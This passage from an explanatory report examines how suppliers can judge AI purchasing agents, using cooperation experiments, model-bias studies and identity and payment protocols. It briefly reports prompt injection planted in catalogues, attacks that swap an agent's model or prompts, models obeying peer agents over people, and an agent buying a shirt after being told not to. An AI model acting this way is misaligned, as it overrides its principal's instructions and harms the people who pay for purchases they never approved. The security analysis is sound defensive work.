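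### A group game with no detectable penalty

More recent work has found conditions in which the penalty is small or absent. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied 236 people in groups of three people and one bot, labelled either human or AI. The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to its contributor.

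The researchers predicted that people would contribute less when the fourth player carried an AI label, but average contributions in the two conditions differed by only 0.4 tokens, which was not statistically significant. Because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference, they also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any difference above a chosen size. The data ruled out an effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction.

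Five tokens is 5% of what each player received, but about an eighth of the roughly 41 tokens people typically contributed. The researchers did not preregister the equivalence test. Their analysis also allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, although the three people in a group saw the same totals and influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than reported. Of the 236 participants, 44 said they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them widened the estimated gap from about 1 token to about 3, in the direction of a machine penalty, but it was still not statistically significant.

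The main limit on the result is that after each round participants learned the group's total and their own earnings, but not what any other player had contributed. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round, some contributed nothing, and others matched the group's previous average. These strategies also made no significant difference to how much people contributed. People reacted detectably to neither the AI's label nor its conduct, so the experiment does not show that they judged it by conduct instead of label. Mutzner and colleagues call the equivalence "bounded" because it may depend on group-level feedback.

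Participants in the game also could not exploit only the AI, because holding back tokens hurt the two other people as well. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation in that study, but the machine penalty disappeared only when players could also reward one another.

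The public goods result applies less directly to a supplier, which sees whether each buyer pays. It would fit a marketplace that pooled all buyers' payments and gave each seller an average share better, because a seller there would notice that receipts had fallen but could not tell whether an AI agent or a human buyer had defaulted.

### Talking to GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment in which players could see exactly what their partner did. They had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game was expected to last five rounds.

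Three groups knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. One group could not chat with it, one chatted before the first round of each game, and one chatted before every round. Participants in a fourth group played against each other and chatted before every round.

Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One conversation before play raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one more percentage point. With chat before every round, there was no sign of a machine penalty. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

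The group that could not chat shows how slowly people may respond to good conduct. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of its games with this group. After that it mostly played tit-for-tat, copying whatever the other player did in the previous round. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points, while one who always defects can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Even so, about 40% of these participants were best described as always defecting. With experience, mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

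Conversation can make such a difference, even though promises in a chat are not binding, because the game is repeated. Both players gain by settling on cooperation, and each can answer a defection by defecting in the next round. Players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, though they carried out threats to punish only about half the time. A buyer who plans to take one delivery and disappear has no similar reason to keep a promise. A clerk might still respond to a friendly, fluent agent as the participants did, even though she could learn much less from the conversation.

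The participants also seem to have played differently with an AI than with a person. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat best described the play of 40% of people facing another person and of nobody facing GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation best described the play of 40% of people facing GPT-5.2 and 15% of those facing a person, though this second difference fell just short of significance. The estimates are uncertain because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds in the GPT-5.2 group came after a defection.

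If the difference is real, it could cost a supplier money. A supplier that cooperates unconditionally keeps shipping on credit after a missed payment, when one following tit-for-tat would stop. Unconditional cooperation did little harm in the experiment because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. It would do much more harm with a purchasing agent whose principal wanted to delay payment.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the label, because the partner's behavior changed along with it. GPT-5.2 cooperated more reliably than human partners did, and people may have been responding to that. No group played against humans without chat, so it is unclear whether the 49% figure already included a machine penalty. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, and the other two played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect the difference in location not to matter because both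 laboratories recruit similar students, but they could not check.

### Why the findings diverge

One possible reason is that the AI partners behaved differently. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment that kept the AI label and varied the agents' conduct. Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds, knew whether it was a person or a machine, and exchanged two rounds of messages with it before choosing whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with people, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

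The low cooperation with generous agents fits what Karpus and colleagues found about exploitation. A partner that always cooperates is the safest to rely on but also the safest to cheat. Cooperation rates are therefore a poor measure of trust, because a participant may defect out of suspicion or out of confidence that the partner will cooperate anyway.

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, labelled as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. They report that GPT-4 Turbo played all three. The label still affected most measures of cooperation. The sample was small, and every participant saw all three labels in turn, which may have drawn unusual attention to them. But the result suggests that repeated play does not by itself remove the effect of a label.

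The table compares the main experiments on features that might explain their results.

| Experiment | Same partner for several rounds | Players could talk | Cooperation with AI compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | No | No | Lower |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | No | No | About the same |
| *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, fair agents | No | Yes | About the same |
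| The same experiment, always-cooperative agents | No | Yes | Lower |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Yes, in a mixed group | No | No detectable difference |
| Anwar and Georgalos, chat before every round | Yes | Yes | No lower |

No single feature explains all the results. People still took advantage of always-cooperative agents they could talk to, so conversation alone is not enough. Repeated interaction with the same partner is not necessary, since the fair agents did as well as people even when partners changed every round. The Japanese participants showed no penalty even without conversation or repeated interaction.

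The most likely explanation combines several of these features. When people feel less guilt about cheating a machine, they cheat it if doing so harms neither themselves nor other people. But GPT-5.2 could retaliate in the next round, and selfishness in the public goods game also hurt two humans. It is harder to explain how participants treated the fair agents, because they would not meet the same agent again. The messages probably helped in that case, perhaps by making clear that the agent expected fair treatment in return. Growing familiarity with chatbots may also have reduced the penalty since 2019, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the five-game study reacted badly to language models.

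These results also bear on whether worse treatment makes disclosure a costly signal. The penalty for disclosing varies with the country, the game and whether the players can talk. Where there was a penalty, it affected the always-cooperative agents but not the fair ones, so it does not fall mainly on bad agents. A buyer that plans to default also has little to fear from being overcharged, because it does not intend to pay.

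### Trust in people who admit using AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI in their work than in those that said nothing. The effect held for professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that people see work done with AI as less legitimate, meaning less proper.

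Schilke and Reimann studied trust in people who disclose their own AI use, which is a different question from whether a supplier should trust an AI purchasing agent. If Firm B's purchasing manager tells the supplier that she used AI to draft an order, the supplier is still dealing with her, though it might wonder whether she checked the quantities. With a purchasing agent, there may be no manager reading the order, and the supplier has to judge the software and the firm behind it. Schilke and Reimann also compared people who disclosed AI use with people who stayed silent, while the game experiments compared a partner labelled AI with one labelled human. A person can lose trust by admitting to AI use even if the audience would have trusted an AI agent with the same task.

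They also found that people were trusted even less when someone else revealed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. If the same held for agents, an operator's choice would depend on the risk of exposure. Suppose disclosure costs an operator 1,000 in lost business and exposure costs 2,000. Staying silent is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Honest and dishonest operators could make the same calculation, so the decision to disclose might be better evidence of how easily suppliers detect agents than of whether the operator pays its bills.

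### When the reader is an AI agent

The supplier may also use a language model to read its orders, in which case the label's effect depends on how that model responds to it. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested how models react to being told who the other player is. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, all older than the leading models of 2026, in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, a model received 10 points and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split between the two players. Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the first two of the three studies, the claim that they were playing themselves was false.

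That one change of description moved average contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10, and the direction depended on the other instructions. When both models were instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less on average if it was told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximise their own points, it contributed 3 points more. For every model except Llama 4, gaps of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before the models had seen each other play, so these early gaps cannot have been a response to conduct.

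The effect was also sensitive to the experimental setup. In a second study, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped asking the models for their reasoning and no longer reminded them each round who the opponent was. Most of the differences shrank to less than 1 point, and some changed direction. For example, when GPT-4o had neutral instructions and its opponent had selfish ones, being told it was playing itself raised its contribution by 2.1 points in the first study but lowered it by 0.8 in the second. In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions then contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, the reverse of its pattern in the two-player games.

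Long and Teplica did not test a condition in which the models were told they faced a human, though they suggest it for future work. Their results therefore show that models can be sensitive to a statement about identity, but not whether "I am an AI agent" makes them more or less cooperative than "I am a person" would. A supplier could not safely use these results to predict how its own software would react, since a small change to the software's instructions might reverse the reaction. In separate security tests, some models have complied with requests from peer agents that they refused when people made them.

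A larger study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), gave twelve models pairs of items with the same content but different source names, such as two versions of a news story attributed to different newspapers. Several models consistently chose some sources over others, and the larger models generally had stronger preferences. The labels named publishers, journals and shops, so the study does not measure reactions to an AI label, but it shows that a source's name can influence a model even when the content is identical.

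Some of this influence was sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Other results are more worrying for a firm that lets software assess its counterparties. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it appeared under its name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. The model evidently did not always connect the two, and the researchers warn that impersonators could exploit such weaknesses. A fraudster who put a well-known firm's name on an order might benefit from that firm's standing.

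When Khan and colleagues told models choosing between news articles not to favour any source, the models kept favouring the same ones, in some cases more strongly. But when the researchers told GPT-4.1-Nano to concentrate on price while choosing between sellers on Amazon, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. This suggests that telling the supplier's software to ignore a buyer's name or label may do little. Telling it which evidence to use, such as the buyer's record of paying invoices, is more promising, though the researchers did not test that instruction.

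### AI-AI bias

The experiments behind the phrase "AI-AI bias" tested how models respond to AI-written text, not to a counterparty that says it is an AI. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to choose. It did the same with abstracts of scientific papers. The prompts did not say who had written each text, so the models could react only to differences in the writing. The study did not test whether the models recognised which text was AI-written.

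The version of the study published in PNAS in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries. Each of five models chose between human texts and texts written by all five models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that when GPT-4 had written a product's description, every model chose that product between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose it 36% of the time.

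The models may have chosen GPT-4's abstracts because they were better. In the early version, human judges also tended to choose them over human ones, about 60% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore claim clear evidence of bias only for products, where people usually preferred the human text. Some models also tended to pick whichever option came first, as GPT-4 did about 75% of the time in the product task. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this tendency from favouring either author, but it can hide part of a real preference.

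Żatuchin used the study's public data, with 21,828 valid choices, to test whether models favour their own writing over other models' writing. He compared how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose other models' texts, adjusting for how attractively each model wrote and how often each chose model-written text in general. For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Over all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is compatible with no advantage. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true advantage of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

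The reanalysis leaves the main finding intact. The models shared a preference for model-written text, regardless of which model wrote it. Żatuchin is the sole author and is affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI, but he used public counts that other researchers can check. His result also fits the original design better than the claim in the early version's subtitle that language models favour "their own generated content".

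This preference could matter to a supplier whose software screens orders, even if no order carried a label. The software might rate an agent's order above a human buyer's only because a language model wrote it. A fraudster can get the same advantage by having a language model write the order. The supplier can reduce the risk by having its software extract the amount, delivery address and payment terms into fixed fields, and by keeping the covering message out of the credit decision.

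## Proving which agent it is and who answers for it

Anyone can type "buying for Firm B" at the top of an order. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by evidence that is not much better, such as the user-agent string and the IP address. The user-agent string is a line of text in which a program names itself, and any other program can copy it. The IP address may belong to a cloud company that rents its machines to many customers. If an order carries a digital signature, the supplier can check it.

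### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a program sign the requests it sends over the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The protocol uses a pair of keys, long numbers that a computer generates together. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one.

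Suppose Firm B runs its own purchasing agent and has its own web domain. A signed order then works like this:

1. Firm B publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed location on its domain.
2. The agent prepares the order and chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the supplier's domain and the address of Firm B's directory. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
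3. The agent computes the signature with the private key and sends it with the order.
4. The supplier's server fetches the public key from the directory over an encrypted connection, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. If the check succeeds, the server records the directory's address as the identity of the sender.

The supplier identifies the agent by the address, not the key, so Firm B can change its key regularly and the supplier will still recognise the agent. But the agent chooses which address to send, so the address proves nothing until the supplier has fetched a matching key from it.

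Meunier and Major say a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those parts of the message, not that the operator is honest or that anyone authorised the request. A fraudster could register a domain that looks like Firm B's, publish a key there and pass every check. The supplier therefore has to compare the domain with one it learned another way, such as from an old contract or by calling a number it already had.

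### Altered orders and stolen keys

The minimum signature does not cover the contents of the order. Anyone who obtains it can attach it to a different request to the same supplier until it expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. Someone could change an order for 4,000 to one for 40,000, and the signature would still be valid. Encryption stops outsiders from copying the signature in transit, but a company that handles the supplier's web traffic would see it.

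To prevent this, the agent can compute a digest, a short fingerprint of the order's text, and sign that too. The protocol leaves the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages and has no contents to protect. A supplier that sells on credit should require the digest. It should also reject repeated order numbers, because even a fully signed order can arrive twice.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. Firm B can remove the stolen key from its directory, but suppliers with a saved copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until their copy expires. Copies of the draft's sample directory expire after a day, which is long enough for a thief to place several orders.

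Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group that planned to submit specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft until 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Google has begun testing the protocol but signs only some requests from some of its agents. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still advises websites to rely mainly on the older checks.

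With adoption this low, the supplier can infer almost nothing about the sender from an unsigned order. A missing signature would be more informative if Firm B's agent had signed every previous order.

The working group's charter covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes interfaces built for software, including those between agents. The protocol therefore applies when Firm B's agent fills in the order form on the supplier's website. If the agent instead sends the order directly to the supplier's agent, the two firms need a separate arrangement, although they could use the same signature format.

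### Why agents are hard to identify

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains why an AI agent can't be identified by a single body, as a person can at a passport office, or relied on to behave the same way until someone changes it, as a conventional program can. An operator can copy a model and run thousands of instances at once. The operator can also change the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, or give the agent new tools, without changing its name or credentials. Many agents keep no memory from one task to the next. The same model can also respond differently to the same input, so proving what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

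Many organisations make the problem worse by sharing credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which work like passwords for software. If ten of Firm B's agents share a key, the supplier can tell only that one of the ten placed the order. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records show that the employee placed the order.

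### Operator, instance and principal

Web Bot Auth identifies the service that sent a request, which may not be the buyer. Suppose Firm B rents its purchasing agent from a software company that signs requests for all its customers. The supplier would learn which software company sent the order, but not which customer it was for. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes an example from Cloudflare, a company that handles and protects web traffic, in which a personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. In a dispute over a purchase, the shop cannot prove which client authorised it, because the shop dealt only with Ezra.

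The protocol does not show that a user approved anything, and the working group has ruled out authenticating the user. A request can carry several signatures, so Firm B could add its own to the software company's. But Meunier and Major specify that even a signature covering another signature does not express authorisation or consent.

An operator can identify each instance of an agent by giving it a separate key. The supplier could then block one faulty instance without refusing all of Firm B's orders. Large operators can automate this with a system such as SPIFFE, which checks a running process and issues it a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a certificate authenticates "the container and not the content". The supplier knows which process sent the order, but not whether someone has manipulated the agent running inside it.

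To prove that it represents Firm B, an agent needs a credential from Firm B itself. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) separates authenticating the agent from authenticating the user and recording what that user delegated. Services often cannot tell an agent's actions from the user's own, so South recommends "on-behalf-of" credentials, which identify both the agent and the party it represents. Firm B could issue its agent a signed token of this kind, and the supplier could check it against Firm B's public key to confirm that Firm B had appointed the agent. Whether the appointment extends to a debt of 40,000 depends on the agent's authorisation scope, discussed in the next section.

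### Checking the model and its instructions

Even a token from Firm B would not show whether someone had replaced the agent's model or rewritten its instructions. Attestation is a way to check this. The agent supplies evidence of what it is running, and the receiver compares that evidence with an approved configuration.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a version that works between organisations. The agent's organisation records the approved model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt in the agent's identity token. A hash is a short code that changes if the text changes. Each request carries a signed report of the agent's current configuration, and the receiving organisation rejects the request if the report does not match the token.

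They tested the design in a simulation with five models and 14 kinds of attack. When an attacker secretly replaced the agent's model, the system without defences never stopped the attack, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. Adding attestation stopped every such attack, and raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts and from 81% to 100% for altered tools. These perfect scores are expected, because a program that compares two hashes will always detect a difference. The simulation also ran the check inside a single process, so it did not test whether a dishonest operator could send a false report from its own computers. Preventing that would require something like secure hardware that measures the software independently.

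A more basic limit for the supplier is that Firm B decides what counts as approved. An agent with an approved prompt to pay as late as possible would still pass. The supplier sees only the hash, so it knows that the instructions are unchanged but not what they are. Nguyen and Husain also say that attestation cannot stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a product catalogue, and leaves the system prompt unchanged.

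An agent's behaviour might reveal a change that a false report hides. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that an operator builds a good reputation with one model and then swaps in a malicious one. It proposes combining a hash of the model, a "behavioural fingerprint" (a record of how the agent normally performs), the agent's keys and a link to a responsible person. But an honest agent's behaviour also varies, so a strict test would reject some sound agents, while a loose one would miss a replacement that behaved normally until a large order arrived.

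### How often false identities succeed

Nguyen and Husain's simulation also tested how well an agent stops requests from impostors. With no identity checks, it stopped only 20% of requests from outsiders without credentials, and only because the model sometimes refused. Requiring a signature stopped all of them. When attackers used forged certificates, checking only the signature stopped just 56% of attempts, because they could sign with a real key that no recognised organisation had vouched for. Also checking who had issued the certificate raised this to 100%.

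The results without checks are the most useful to the supplier, because they show how little it can rely on a language model to notice an impostor. They do not show how common impostors are, since the researchers generated every attack themselves. The researchers also used other AI models to judge the outcomes.

Figures from outside the laboratory often come from companies with a product to sell. Biometric Update reports that SEON, which sells fraud prevention, polled 2,026 American adults and found that 43% doubted they could tell whether an agent's request was legitimate. The poll measures people's confidence, not the rate of spoofing. Search Engine Journal calls scrapers that pose as Google's crawler a persistent problem but gives no rate. The supplier can't use either source to estimate how many orders in Firm B's name are fake.

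### Traceable identity and the work at NIST

Governments and companies increasingly treat agent identity as a basic requirement. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under one of them, traceable identity, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that have a defined scope, expire, and cannot be passed on by the agent. This should let counterparties check whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute actions afterwards, and help operators intervene when an agent malfunctions.

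The principle also says who should do what. Model developers should announce important changes to a model, so that agents using it have to prove their configuration again, and the organisation deploying an agent manages its credentials. This would help with the swapped model, provided that the deploying organisation is honest. The principle is harder to apply to agents that exist for only a few seconds, because a permanent credential makes little sense for them.

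In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed guidance. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants every agent to have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all the tenets. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, so for now a supplier cannot ask Firm B for a certificate of compliance.

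### The privacy objection

If every agent has to name its principal, other parties can follow that principal from one service to another. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that this could reveal more than web tracking does. A browsing history may show that someone looked at several airlines, while her agent's instructions may show that she needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Flanagan adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

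One reply is to ask for only as much identification as the risk warrants. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity propose four levels. At the lowest, a website can identify only the agent. The second level lets it link a user's requests within a session, and the third lets it link them across sessions. The highest, for high-risk actions, requires an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID. This answers the objection for ordinary browsing but not at the highest level, where a permanent identifier allows the tracking that Flanagan fears. Tools for Humanity also has a commercial interest, since it offers a credential of this kind, World ID.

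Another reply is to avoid identifying the sender at all. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF working group scheduled as much time for this proposal as for Web Bot Auth at its July 2026 meeting. As a more modest safeguard, Meunier and Major say that keys in their own protocol should represent a company or a role rather than an individual.

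The objection is strong against a rule that every agent must name its principal, because most requests do not need a name. A shop has little reason to ask who is buying a book if the buyer pays in advance. The objection is much weaker for credit, because the supplier would be lending to Firm B and cannot collect a debt from an anonymous buyer. Firm B still has a legitimate interest in keeping its purchases confidential, since suppliers could compare its orders and work out what it was planning to make. It can name itself to each supplier without giving them all the same agent identifier.

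### What a verified signature is worth to the supplier

Suppose the order arrives with a valid signature that covers its full contents, and the supplier has independently confirmed Firm B's domain. The supplier then knows that the message comes from an agent registered to Firm B, unless someone has stolen the key. How much this raises the chance of payment depends on how many bad orders come from impostors.

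Suppose 800 of 1,000 orders in Firm B's name would lead to payment and 200 would not. This example assumes that Firm B's agents sign every order and that impostors can't. If 100 of the 200 bad orders come from impostors, checking signatures leaves 800 good orders out of 900, which raises the chance of payment from 0.80 to 0.89. The gain is much larger than the one from the AI label, but the chance of payment is still just below the 0.9 threshold. The table shows the results for other shares of bad orders from impostors, all invented.

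| Share of bad orders from impostors | Chance of payment with a valid signature | Expected value of shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.84 | −2,316 |
| 50% | 0.89 | −444 |
| 75% | 0.94 | +1,647 |
| 90% | 0.98 | +3,024 |

The signature justifies shipping only if impostors account for more than about 56% of the bad orders. Checking identity may be enough if impersonation is the main danger, but it helps much less if most losses come from real customers that run out of money, because an insolvent firm's agent can still sign.

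The signature also strengthens the supplier's position in a dispute. If the two firms had used a shared password, Firm B could claim that the supplier forged the order, since both firms knew the password. But only someone with Firm B's private key could have produced the signature, so Firm B would have to argue that someone stole the key or that its agent acted without permission.

That second argument might be true. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the general point that an identity layer for agents lets a website identify who is asking but doesn't help it decide whether to agree. If Firm B's agent misread a stock figure, or followed an instruction that someone had planted in a catalogue, it would sign the order in the same way, and the supplier would have no indication that Firm B did not want the goods.

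## Authorisation scope: what the agent may do

An agent's authorisation scope is the set of actions, amounts, partners and dates that its principal has permitted. Suppose Firm B lets its purchasing agent spend up to 50,000 a month with vendors on an approved list. If suppliers can verify those terms before shipping, they can refuse an order that Firm B never allowed, even if it carries the agent's genuine signature.

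Security engineers try to give an agent only the access its task requires, so that a mistake or a hijacking does less damage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list this rule, called least privilege, first among the ten principles that came out of the Singapore meeting. It is harder to apply to an agent, which plans its own steps, than to a conventional program, whose makers know beforehand what it will do. South warns that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with least privilege.

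### What a signed permission contains

The World Bank has recommended a list of items that every grant of authority should record, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. The table applies the list to Firm B.

| Item | Firm B's entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | Firm B |
| Grantor | Firm B's head of purchasing |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key |
| Permitted acts and limits | Order parts from listed vendors, on credit of up to 30 days, for up to 50,000 a month |
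| Validity period | 1 to 31 October |
| Status | Active |
| Further delegation | Allowed, within the same limits |

The entry on credit matters to the supplier because permission to spend money does not necessarily include permission to borrow it. It also matters who granted the permission, since a junior employee may have no power to commit the firm to 50,000 a month. The World Bank found that national identity systems work well for confirming who approved an agent's action, but that proving an agent represents a company is still hard.

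Firm B signs this permission with its private key and gives it to the agent. The agent sends it with the order, which it signs with its own key. The supplier's software then checks that:

1. Firm B's signature on the permission is valid.
2. The key that signed the order is the one named in the permission, so that a thief who copied the permission cannot use it without the key.
3. The supplier is on the vendor list, and the goods, credit terms and amount are within the limits.
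4. The date falls within the validity period.
5. Firm B has not revoked the permission.

The supplier should refuse the order if any check fails. The fifth check requires asking Firm B, because a revoked permission looks exactly like a valid one. If Firm B instead issued permissions that expire quickly, the supplier would not need to ask, but a revoked permission would remain usable until it expired. The supplier also cannot assume that Firm B will revoke permissions promptly. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, cites a survey of 383 IT and security professionals in which fewer than 25% of organisations had formally adopted policies for creating and removing AI identities. A security company commissioned the survey.

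The monthly limit causes a similar difficulty, because the supplier sees only its own orders. If the limit is 50,000 and the agent has already spent 30,000 with other vendors in October, an order for 40,000 takes the total to 70,000. The order still appears to the supplier to be within the limit. To prevent this, Firm B has to keep a running total and confirm each order, or issue a separate permission for each purchase.

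### Access tokens

Many online services already handle delegated access with OAuth, a standard protocol that lets a program use someone's account without knowing the password. Suppose Firm B has an account on the supplier's ordering website. An employee logs in, sees that the agent is requesting permission to "view prices and place orders", and approves. The supplier's system then issues the agent an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The token covers only the approved actions and expires after a set time, and the supplier can cancel it earlier.

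South finds that OAuth works well when an agent operates within one organisation's systems while its user is present. It may be inadequate when the agent works across organisations, runs unattended for a long time, or serves several people with different permissions. South also expects that, as agents multiply, people will face thousands of approval requests and start approving them by reflex. A single broad approval would avoid this, but it would violate the principle of least privilege by giving the agent more permissions than it needs.

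Some agents avoid tokens by operating a website through its screen, as a person would. South notes that this bypasses the controls built into software interfaces. If an employee lends such an agent her login, it can do whatever she can do on the site.

A valid token can give an agent more power than its principal intended for a particular task. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using a token that allows purchases, which the person approved weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider, so the shop cannot know about it.

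### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sends the limits on what the agent may do along with the purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

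AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than 1,000 dollars and will be away when they go on sale. The agent turns the request into limits and repeats them back. The person approves and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software rather than a language model. These signed limits are "open" mandates because they do not yet refer to a particular purchase. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows. One sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour.

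When the tickets go on sale, the merchant sends the agent a signed checkout with the items and the price. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact checkout and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the payment companies check it against the limits on payment. If the merchant cannot tell whether the purchase satisfies a limit, it can require the person to return and confirm.

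AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional, predictable code to run every check. A persuasive message from the agent therefore cannot affect whether the purchase passes. This is a considerable advantage over asking a language model to judge whether an order looks authorised.

AP2 secures payments made at the time of purchase, but the supplier gives Firm B 30 days to pay. AP2's first version covers cards and similar methods. If Firm B's agent paid by card, the supplier would not have to wait for its money, though Firm B could still dispute the charge. If the agent ordered on credit, a checkout mandate could show that it had permission to order the goods, but the supplier would still depend on Firm B to pay the invoice.

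### The August 2026 critique

Luitel accepts that Google's AP2 protocol can show which limits a user approved and what information each company received. He objects that when an agent buys something its user did not approve, AP2 does not decide who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. AP2's specification does leave retention, retrieval and the handling of disputes to others. Luitel's article is more favourable than its full headline, which claims that the protocol is "no help" with unapproved purchases.

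The shirt example is a stronger argument against broad access tokens than against AP2. The shopper never approved a purchase, so there would be no mandate for one, and a merchant that required a mandate would have stopped the sale. AP2 helps less if the agent converts the request into the wrong limits and the user approves them without reading carefully. The merchant would then find a valid mandate for something the user did not want. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's original words alongside the approved limits, so investigators can compare them.

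Luitel also wants every company involved in a task to record the same reference number. Otherwise the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may each hold accurate records that nobody can connect. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require evidence that connects the companies' records. NIST's initial project covers agents operating inside organisations but excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The supplier would see Firm B's agent as coming from such a source.

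### Passing authority to another agent

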